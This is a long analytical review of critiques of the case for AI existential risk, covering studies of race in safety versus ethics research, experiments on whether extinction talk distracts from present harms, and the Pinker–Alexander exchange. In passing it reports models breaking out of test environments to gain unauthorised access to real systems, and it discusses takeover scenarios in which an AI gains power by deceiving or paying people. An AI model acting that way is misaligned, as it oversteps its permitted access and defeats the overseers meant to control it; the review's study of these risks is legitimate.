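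Six more safety papers mention race in passing, for example as a dataset label, which makes eight in all. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences. Only three use any safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

Silva and Oduro conclude that all three predictions hold, but the evidence for the first is a little mixed. The number of ethics papers that focus on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of all papers at the conferences rose from 0.24% to 0.34%. But the share of safety papers grew about thirteenfold in the same period.

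Catastrophe is almost as rare a topic in the safety papers as race. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control (keeping a system in check even if it works against its users). By comparison, 761 are about interpretability, the study of how models work inside, 422 are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 398 are about training models to behave as intended.

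Silva and Oduro go too far when they conclude from the figure of 28 that the field hardly studies the dangers it warns about, because they gave each paper only one main topic. A paper on training methods may well bear on the aims premise, and so may the 113 papers on how people could supervise systems whose work they can't easily check.

Much of the research on catastrophe also never reaches these conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. METR's measurements and Anthropic's risk reports come from organisations in that ecosystem, and Ahmed found other research on web forums. So the 2,182 papers are an imperfect sample of the community that Ahmed studied and that Gebru and Torres trace to eugenics. Many of the papers may be by engineers who simply want chatbots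 to refuse dangerous requests. If so, the history of transhumanism probably doesn't explain what their abstracts leave out.

### What the definitions settle in advance

Silva and Oduro define harms to people and groups as a matter of ethics, so a paper on racial bias in a chatbot normally counts as ethics. They acknowledge that this makes the finding that race research is ethics "partly true by construction". They chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it in the policies that determine which risks require action.

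The definitions affect the comparison between 11% and 78% even more. A paper is classed as ethics if it is about harm to people, so most ethics abstracts mention such harm, as expected. The coding rules also say that catastrophic risk alone does not count as harm to people, so an abstract that warned only of human extinction could be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

Interpretability papers also lower the safety figure, because only 2% of them mention harm to people. Excluding them would raise it to about 16%, still far below 78%. Even among the safety papers that evaluate harmful or untrustworthy behaviour, the figure is only 26%. The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on the rules used for the count.

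Silva and Oduro try to avoid the problem with three measures that they say do not depend on how they classified a paper. The first is how often safety papers mention race. This does depend on the classification, since most papers on racial bias had already been classified as ethics papers. The second is the vocabulary that authors use for racial harm. The prompt included each paper's class before the model coded the vocabulary, which could have influenced its coding.

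The third measure, where papers on race appear, is independent. 55% of them appear at conferences that publish 2.5% of all papers, but this is evidence about technical conferences in general. Even among ethics papers, only about 4% focus on race at the machine-learning and language conferences, compared with nearly 10% at the ethics conferences.

Because the study covers only titles and abstracts, it would also miss a safety paper that reports results for different racial groups in a table. Silva and Oduro say they measured what each field chooses to put forward. This is a fair description, but it is a narrower claim than that safety research "does not address anti-Blackness".

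A different definition of AI safety would change the result. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, and propose that it include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On their definition, most of the 4,226 ethics papers would also be safety papers, and safety research would include dozens of mentions of Black communities. Silva and Oduro could reply that companies and governments don't use the word that way. Silva and Oduro's strongest finding may be about the word "safety" itself, since a harm called "bias" does not trigger the procedures that companies have built for "safety".

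### Whether specialisation would look the same

Specialisation among AI researchers would make all three of Silva and Oduro's predictions come true, whether or not Wynter is right. Researchers who study attacks on chatbots would seldom mention race, even if they thought it important, just as cardiologists seldom write about broken bones. Those who study racial bias would call it bias and publish at the conferences where other people study it.

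Chance can't explain why none of the safety papers named Black communities. If they did so as often as ethics papers, there would be about 40 such papers. Even at the lower rate for ethics papers at technical conferences, there would be more than 25. The counts don't show what causes the difference.

The ethics papers also complicate the explanation from Wynter. More than 98% of them don't name Black communities either, and 137 of the 254 papers that focus on race refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities". This may not surprise Silva and Oduro, who don't consider AI ethics faultless. But if "Man" shapes both fields, something else has to explain the difference between them.

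Roytburg and Miller looked for specialisation in co-authorship, using 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They labelled papers and authors by counting keywords from a list for each field, then linked authors who had written together. They report that 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field, and they attribute the divide more to institutions than to ideas.

Some of their other figures make the two fields look less separate:

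- Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.
- The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller see this as a sign of how fragile the connection is. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86%, so it mostly reflects the fact that a few people in any field write with a great many others.
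- A chain of at most five steps connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. With shuffled labels it would connect 21.5%, so there is some separation. But Roytburg and Miller found that such a chain connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are further from one another than they are from safety researchers.

The two studies also define "safety" differently. Among the 4,317 papers in both datasets, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels, because Roytburg and Miller count general work on robustness as safety. In any case, co-authorship can't show why people don't work together, since specialists such as cardiologists mostly write with others in their field.

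### Results that would tell the explanations apart

Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is. They didn't measure severity, so this is an interpretation. Further counts could test whether ordinary specialisation explains the line instead.

The simplest comparison would be with a technical field that has no connection to existential risk, such as computer security. If abstracts in that field also hardly ever mention race, then safety research resembles other engineering in this respect, and its intellectual roots explain little of the omission. Silva and Oduro coded race only in the ethics and safety papers, so their data can't provide this comparison.

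Knowing which groups safety papers do name would also help. Researchers who specialise in attacks on chatbots would have little reason to mention any particular group. If their abstracts often mention children or office workers, for example, but never Black people, specialisation would be a poor explanation and Wynter's would be much more plausible. The 246 safety abstracts that mention harm to people would be a good place to start.

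The most telling test is harm caused by safety methods themselves. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers present the problem as one of ethics. Specialisation can explain why someone outside safety research discovered it, but is a weaker excuse if safety researchers then ignore it. Safety researchers often check whether a new filter makes a model refuse harmless requests, because that makes the model less useful to everyone. If they routinely run that check but not one for African American English, they are treating a side effect as less important when it falls mainly on Black users.

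The closest evidence so far comes from the 91 safety papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs. None of them makes race a central or substantial topic, whereas about five would if they did so at the same rate as ethics papers. This slightly supports Silva and Oduro, although their rules had already classified most research on bias as ethics.

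Even if specialisation fully explains the counts, it protects people only when someone else is responsible for the harms that the specialists leave out and has enough power to address them. A hospital can let its cardiologists ignore broken bones because it also employs surgeons who set them. Silva and Oduro point out that the safety policies of leading AI companies set thresholds for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that a company must act when one is crossed. Most of these policies have no such threshold for racial discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's policy, under which an independent ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

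## Surveys, experiments and policy cases: does talk of extinction distract?

Few AI companies set a threshold for racial discrimination in their safety policies, as one would expect if talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI already causes. Critics made that accusation loudly in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

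Alarm had been building since the summer, when both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the technology (Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

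Critics replied with two claims that they often treat as one. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a popular objection that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses philosophically. The second is that such talk serves AI companies, either by advertising a supposedly all-powerful product or by helping them avoid regulation. Either claim could be true without the other. A frightening prediction might attract investors without reducing anyone's concern about biased software, or it might push bias out of the news and scare investors away.

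### Distraction, advertising and framing

Lennard (2026) makes the first claim in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. In her view, presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and the use of AI in war while technology executives get rich. The claim predates the September alarm. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes that kind of dismissal, quotes the editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

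Richard Seymour makes both claims in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. A technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, so a warning about it is also a reason to invest. The danger also gives conscientious people a reason to build the technology before someone worse does, which is the argument O'Sullivan heard from his reluctant prophet. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he describes how their warnings help the industry.

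Adam Becker made a similar argument before Coxon resigned, in an *Atlantic* article that discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes his view that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem. Becker thinks sincere warnings do this too. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are harsher in their book *The AI Con*, which the Religion News Service article also quotes. They accept that some people who sign statements about AI risk are worried, but say others are running a con to win investment or research funding.

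In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks journalists therefore asked too little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and that the real counter-argument is about "the framing" rather than the probabilities. Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an authority on extinction. But a 10% chance that everyone dies would matter under any framing, so sceptics eventually have to dispute the probability itself.

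### Three experiments on headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments that tested whether talk of extinction lowers people's concern about present harms. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants saw headlines about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Each set had five headlines with a few lines of text. They came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across sets. Participants rated statements about each kind of outcome in up to three ways: whether AI could cause it ("capability"), how likely it was within ten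 years, and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact").

If extinction talk distracts, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows by how many scale points their ratings differed from the control group's. A minus sign indicates distraction, and a dash means the article does not report the difference for that study.

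| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

P is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The values here include a correction for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without it, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck if no headline changed anyone's mind.

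Six of the seven differences are positive. Only one, in Study 1, clearly remains significant after the correction. In that study, contrary to the distraction claim, reading about extinction made people think AI slightly more capable of causing everyday harm as well.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just misses the threshold and concerns impact, arguably the rating closest to what critics fear. Study 3 tried to replicate this result with more people and found a small rise instead. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A calculation from Study 3's uncorrected P values suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of its ten-point ratings. The article's title therefore slightly overstates its findings, which are compatible with a slight distraction but not a large one.

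The headlines were also a weak treatment, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on a five-point scale. On the ten-point version, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the correction. Participants read five headlines once, so the results can't establish what weeks of coverage would do. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants from an online panel and balanced them by ideology and gender, but the participants were not a random sample of either country.

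More importantly, participants in the experiments could rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister with time for one bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to leave something out. Researchers could run a harder test by asking people to divide a sum of money between research on discrimination and research on loss of control, and seeing whether the headlines changed the split. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

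### A finite pool of worry

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, nevertheless give a reason to expect distraction. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which worrying more about one danger leaves less worry for the rest. They think some extinction threats also attract a disproportionate share of worry because they are more charismatic, just as people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They compare Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, to the tiger and climate change to the mole-rat.

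They distinguish two kinds of cause for a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a film. They suspect that ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence and that Hollywood films caused the rest of the increase.

The distinction is useful, but Agar and Vilaça say they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can't show that people worry about it too much. Films might have moved public worry closer to the right level, as Agar and Vilaça think a disaster film may once have done for climate change. They also point out that nuclear launch codes are unlikely to be on Reddit or Wikipedia for a language model to learn. This is an objection to the plot of *Terminator 2*, but the standard case for concern doesn't depend on launch codes.

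The pool of worry may also be less fixed than the metaphor suggests, since worries about extinction and everyday harm rose together in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. That doesn't test Agar and Vilaça's main fear, though, because both worries were about AI. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants how important other social issues were, but their article analyzes only the ratings of AI, and they left the question out of the third study.

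The prospect of extinction by AI may not grip the public much outside films. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and to children were the strongest. One explanation comes from the philosopher Günther Anders, whom Mudd discusses in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*. Writing after Hiroshima, Anders argued that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine. Mudd adds that people can at least picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud, while losing control of a superintelligence is an abstraction. This might be why Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms, though a rating scale that stops at ten could have produced the same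 result.

Coxon's huge audience shows that a warning of extinction can spread, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, stresses that many other warnings had not. Perhaps Coxon's spread because a man walking out of his job makes a better story than an estimate of probability.

Researchers could use the alarm to test the distraction claim by checking newspaper archives to see whether fewer stories than usual about data centres, military AI or biased software appeared that month. Lennard and Seymour both used the alarm to write about present harms, and Franzen used it to warn about people who oppress and kill others with AI. Three articles prove little, but they suggest that talk of extinction can prompt coverage of present harms.

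### Money and law

Talk of extinction more plausibly diverts money than worry, because a grant can be spent only once. But Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers suggests that safety research did not displace ethics research as it grew, since ethics roughly kept its share. Ethics research might still have grown faster if safety had attracted less money and fewer students.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is the most direct study in law of how stories about risk shape policy. It compares manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, the investor Marc Andreessen, and DAIR, Gebru's institute. It concludes that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. MIRI's remedy is an international "off switch" for superintelligence, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is research controlled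 by the communities it affects. One text per camp is a small sample, and MIRI's warning isn't fatalistic, because it is conditional.

Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same stories in policy. Their examples give the distraction claim mixed support:

- **European Union.** The AI Act of 2024 puts stricter duties on high-risk uses of AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that scholarship on present harms informed it, and that it concentrates on those harms. Legislators finished the Act after the extinction statement of 2023, so the statement did not push present harms out of it.
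- **United States.** President Biden's order of 2023 singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this equates danger with computing power and sidelines harm to workers. But the order also had sections on workers and civil rights. President Trump revoked all of it in January 2025 and issued an order that treats AI as a race for national leadership.
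- **United Kingdom.** Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the AI Security Institute with covering both catastrophic risks and bias. That is too generous, because when the government gave the institute its present name in 2025, it said that bias would not be a focus.

The British case fits the distraction claim best, although the institute's new emphasis was more on national security and crime than on extinction. In the American case, protections against present harms and catastrophic risks ended on the same day, displaced by the view that the main danger is falling behind.

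Policymakers who set aside extinction may still overlook the harms that critics care about. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The Lords listed cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as nearer dangers. The article objects that a focus on immediate harms, as usually described, also fails to capture what AI may do to the global South.

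Sanders and the Pentagon reacted to the September warning in opposite ways. Sanders's bill would restrict the companies whose staff gave the warning, not shield them. It might also slow the building of data centres, so a law prompted by fear of extinction could help with one of the present harms Lennard describes. The warning reached an audience of 100 million, but the Pentagon, which has its own reasons to want powerful AI, rejected it, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

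Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know whether stories reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else, and they recommend interviews to find out. Until someone does that work, a resemblance between a manifesto and a law is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to learn from harms as they happen, and they point out that people harmed by AI rarely receive compensation. This is a real problem, and rules designed only to prevent future incidents don't address it. But learning from accidents works only if the accidents are survivable. They cite nuclear regulators, who rewrote their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and leave open whether there would be a second chance with AI.

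### When a warning is good for business

Warning customers that a product might kill them would usually be terrible advertising. In *Dear AI Companies*, computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious car makers exist. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes one explanation from the journalist Brian Merchant, that a company that sells "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring off customers. The article compares this to the 2019 panic over disinformation on Facebook, which supported Facebook's sales pitch because a site that could swing an election could presumably also sell products.

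Religion News Service cites a Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's assistant Alexa+ as evidence. In it, the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the assistant killing him in several ways. But the joke works only if the fear is silly, so the commercial sells the product by mocking people who worry about it.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies like Anthropic warn about AI and then raise tens of billions of dollars. But these companies were also releasing better models, and investors may have been paying for those. Companies don't need to predict doom to raise money. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has long dismissed such fears, and neither company has struggled to pay for data centres.

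Even if a company does gain from frightening people, the danger may still be real. A firm that sells flood insurance gains when people fear floods, but floods still happen. The firm's motive is a reason to give its word less weight and consult the flood records instead. Like other debunking arguments, an argument based on financial motive does not affect independent evidence. A company that wants customers and light regulation also has a motive to say that its products are safe, so that claim deserves suspicion too.

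Coxon's own motives are mixed. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about extinction. The Next Web reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said senior staff at AI companies are generally more worried than junior ones. This counts against the idea that executives spread a fear they don't feel, though senior staff probably also own more equity.

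Seymour gives one argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so a mistaken goal can't give rise to further ones such as self-preservation. If this were right, it would count against the aims premise. But he allows that treating models as if they had goals can predict their behaviour well, and the standard case for existential risk needs only behaviour that steers towards an outcome.

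The evidence needed for the advertising claim depends on which version a critic defends. Deliberate advertising would leave traces, such as messages in which executives choose a warning for its effect on investors or admit in private that they don't believe it. Seymour and Becker need only show that warnings have that effect. Researchers could give investors two descriptions of the same company, one with a warning of extinction and one without, and compare what they would pay. They could also check whether valuations rise after warnings that come with no new product.

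The claim about a shield is harder to test. A company that opposed Sanders's bill would look hypocritical, but it might honestly believe that a pause in America would let someone more reckless take the lead. If it supported regulation, other critics would say that it wanted rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Critics therefore need to say in advance what a sincere company would do differently. One answer is that it would support a binding rule that cost it more than it cost its competitors, since doing so would make little sense as advertising.

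## How the critiques answer the standard case, and where they do not

A warning can distract people or attract investors and still be correct. Most of the other critiques do not show that the warning is wrong either. The table compares each type of critique with the standard case's premises about capability, aims, power, harm and priority.

| Critique | Premise it touches | What follows if it is right | What it leaves standing |
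|---|---|---|---|
| Origin story: AI stories treat one model of the human as the species | Harm, in Bostrom's wide sense | "Lost potential" may be one group's ideal | Capability, aims and power; extinction as a harm |
| Single plot: doom and salvation are one story | Harm, through words such as "humanity" | A forecast that merely makes a good story deserves less trust | Every premise that has evidence of its own |
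| Whose world: many worlds have already ended | Harm and priority; also power, which it supports | Conquest and genocide count as catastrophes, and rankings based on future population need a defence | Capability and aims; extinction would end every world |
| Lineage: the ideas come from religion, transhumanism and eugenics | Harm; also expert opinion on any premise | Agreement among people with a shared background counts for less | Measurements that don't rely on their opinion |
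| Definition of harm: "safety" leaves out racism | Priority | Companies' safety rules fail to protect some people | The first four premises |
| Distraction: talk of extinction crowds out present harms | Priority | Warnings have a cost, which their benefits must exceed | The first four premises |

The critiques mostly address the premises about harm and priority, the two that depend most on what people value. None gives a direct reason to doubt that AI will surpass people or that developers will struggle to control its aims.

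Carlsmith's first five steps multiply to a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Only his last step, which he puts at 95%, concerns whether that would be an existential catastrophe. If the critics persuaded someone to lower it to 50%, the chance of existential catastrophe would fall to 2.7%, but the chance of disempowerment would still be 5.4%. Accepting all six critiques wouldn't change that 5.4% unless one of them gave a reason to lower an earlier step.

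Critics who never set out to refute the standard case aren't at fault for leaving it unanswered. Wynter, for example, was writing about colonialism in 2003 and barely mentioned AI. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses work like hers to conclude that the danger is imaginary.

### Popular objections, premise by premise

Some sceptics do dispute the predictions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six colleagues collected objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews, restated three of them as arguments with numbered premises, and found none compelling. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

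Swoboda and colleagues test the distraction argument by listing four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, corporate messages about the future, and laws about the future. They ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Critics often answer only the first question. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of existential risk. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. Some of Swoboda and colleagues' evidence is thin, including a 2023 blog post that they cite repeatedly, though the later headline experiments support their conclusion.

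Their second argument is closer to what many humanities critics believe, because it locates the danger in people and institutions:

1. AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or poor regulation.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying takeover by a superintelligence.

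It is hard to say what counts as a failing. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and their combined work might still be dangerous, which would make the first step false. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is also a failing. But if every route to disaster counts as a failing, the first step is true by definition and doesn't help us decide which failings to fix. Deciding that may require studying takeovers, which would be unnecessary if the conclusion were right. The argument still gives a good reason to improve institutions, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend much the same without claiming that this makes other work unnecessary.

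The third argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decline to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that dealing with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice but, unlike him, they think companies are likely to build one unless governments stop them.

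Swoboda and colleagues think that declining to build a dangerous AI is the most promising of these checkpoints, but they doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or cooperate to avoid it. They point out that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. That evidence is weaker now, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training in 2026, though a partial, voluntary slowdown is far from an agreement that would bind every company.

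Their case against the later checkpoints has a weakness. They start from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and infer that it would probably find ways to get resources without human help. But their examples are trading on financial markets and persuading people through social media, which both rely on people. Money can buy electricity only while someone is willing to sell it. The examples do show that an AI could gain a great deal of power while still depending on us, by paying or deceiving the people who run the power stations.

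### A humanist who rejects the argument

Pinker has argued with risk researchers for years. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the "AI 2027" scenario, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport and reward put-downs, and set out four arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). In November, Pinker published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), whose subtitle distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom".

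Pinker is a difficult case for critics who trace the fear of AI to humanism. *Enlightenment Now* argues for "reason, science, humanism, and progress", and few living writers defend the rational human subject more enthusiastically. Yet he thinks the fear is mostly nonsense. His example shows that a person can hold humanist views without fearing AI, though one person can't refute a theory about a culture. He even shares Schuster and Woods's objection that Bostrom never properly defines intelligence.

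Pinker turns that complaint into an argument about what machines will be able to do. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker says that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, the capability and power premises both look weaker.

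Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He says nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together: models that translate well also write better sonnets and make better forecasts, often without special training in each. Psychologists have found similar correlations in people, other primates and rats.

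That is a strong answer to the claim that intelligence is only a collection of separate skills, though METR's results suggest that the skills don't all improve at the same rate. It is a weaker answer to the point about experiment, because an AI that designs a drug still has to wait while patients take it, and AI research itself needs computing power for experiments. Such limits could slow an AI down considerably, but they don't show that it would be slow enough to control. The standard case requires only an advantage large enough to matter, not omniscience. The conquerors of the Americas had such an advantage while knowing very little about where they were.

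*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody by the literary scholar Hollis Robbins, describes more of the November essay. The parody has the novelist Ayn Rand award points to both men, so its summary is not entirely serious. According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone as "moods with decimal points" and regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity from human industry as a safeguard against an apocalypse.

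The remark about moods is fair to the extent that nobody measured these probabilities. But Pinker is also estimating a probability when he calls most of these scenarios "preposterous", since he means that they are very unlikely. Leaving out the number makes his judgement harder to check and no better founded.

The insurance argument is more substantial because it identifies something that an AI would need and people control, but it holds only while people keep that control. Pinker's November essay opens with the passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. By then, the AI has spent about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. "AI 2027" evidently assumes that people are safe while the machines need them and that this need ends, at which point Pinker's insurance would no longer protect them.

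Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. If so, the two disagree mainly about how firms and governments behave when giving up control is profitable. Historians and anthropologists know more about this behavior than about neural networks, but few have applied that knowledge to this step of the argument.

### What the academic papers assume

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such unstated assumptions in *AI going rogue?*, a review of peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 188 different papers. They kept 110 after checking the abstracts and 81 after reading them in full, with at least two of the three reviewers reading each one.

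Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and use games and benchmarks to compare the two. A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Numerical forecasts are common, and they think these make guesses look like measurements. Hardly any papers discuss what a runaway AI would need, such as chips, electricity, investment and political permission. Very few draw on the humanities or social sciences.

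The critiques' best objection is that forecasts neglect material conditions. A forecast in which an AI becomes unstoppable should explain where the AI gets its computers and why nobody cuts off the supply. Bareis and colleagues list questions that readers can ask of any paper, including whether it considers ownership, infrastructure and regulation, and whether it switches from today's AI to a superintelligence without explaining how one becomes the other. Some newer work would do fairly well on these questions. Cotra's model treats computing power as a limit on research, and Davidson considers whether a shortage of it would prevent a runaway.

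The reviewers' other findings show weaknesses in the papers more than in the argument. The standard case doesn't need a conscious machine, so a paper that assumes one could drop that weak premise. The reviewers also covered only journals, leaving out the books and technical reports in which much of the case appears, although they say such publications dominate the debate. And they describe how common each assumption is with words such as "many" and "widespread" instead of counts, which makes the review hard to check or to repeat on newer papers.

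Bareis and colleagues conclude more than their evidence supports. They write early on that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. Yet they end by calling them speculative "wishful worries" that policymakers need not treat as priorities. If a set of papers is badly argued, their writers haven't made the case, but someone else might make it better.

### How critics miss the argument

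The most common failure is to treat the standard case as a product of longtermism or transhumanism. Pinker does this in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he links people who worry about AI to effective altruists who had gone from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers" full of uploaded minds. He also complains that they pile one dubious assumption on another, which is a real objection to any argument with a long chain of premises. But the standard case doesn't depend on settling the galaxy, as the present-day version of its priority premise shows.

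Bareis and colleagues make the same mistake about people. They list Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman as proponents who come from the longtermist movement, and suggest that Andreessen's and Thiel's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen wants free markets for AI, and the administration in which Vance serves revoked Biden's order on AI. Grouping Andreessen with Yudkowsky will mislead anyone who tries to predict what either would support.

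Critics also rebut an example without addressing the argument it illustrates. In September, Pinker repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and named only the paperclip maximiser that uses our bodies as raw material. To answer the argument, a critic has to explain why a capable system with the wrong goal would stop, or why training won't produce such goals. Pinker's point about intelligence does address this wider argument.

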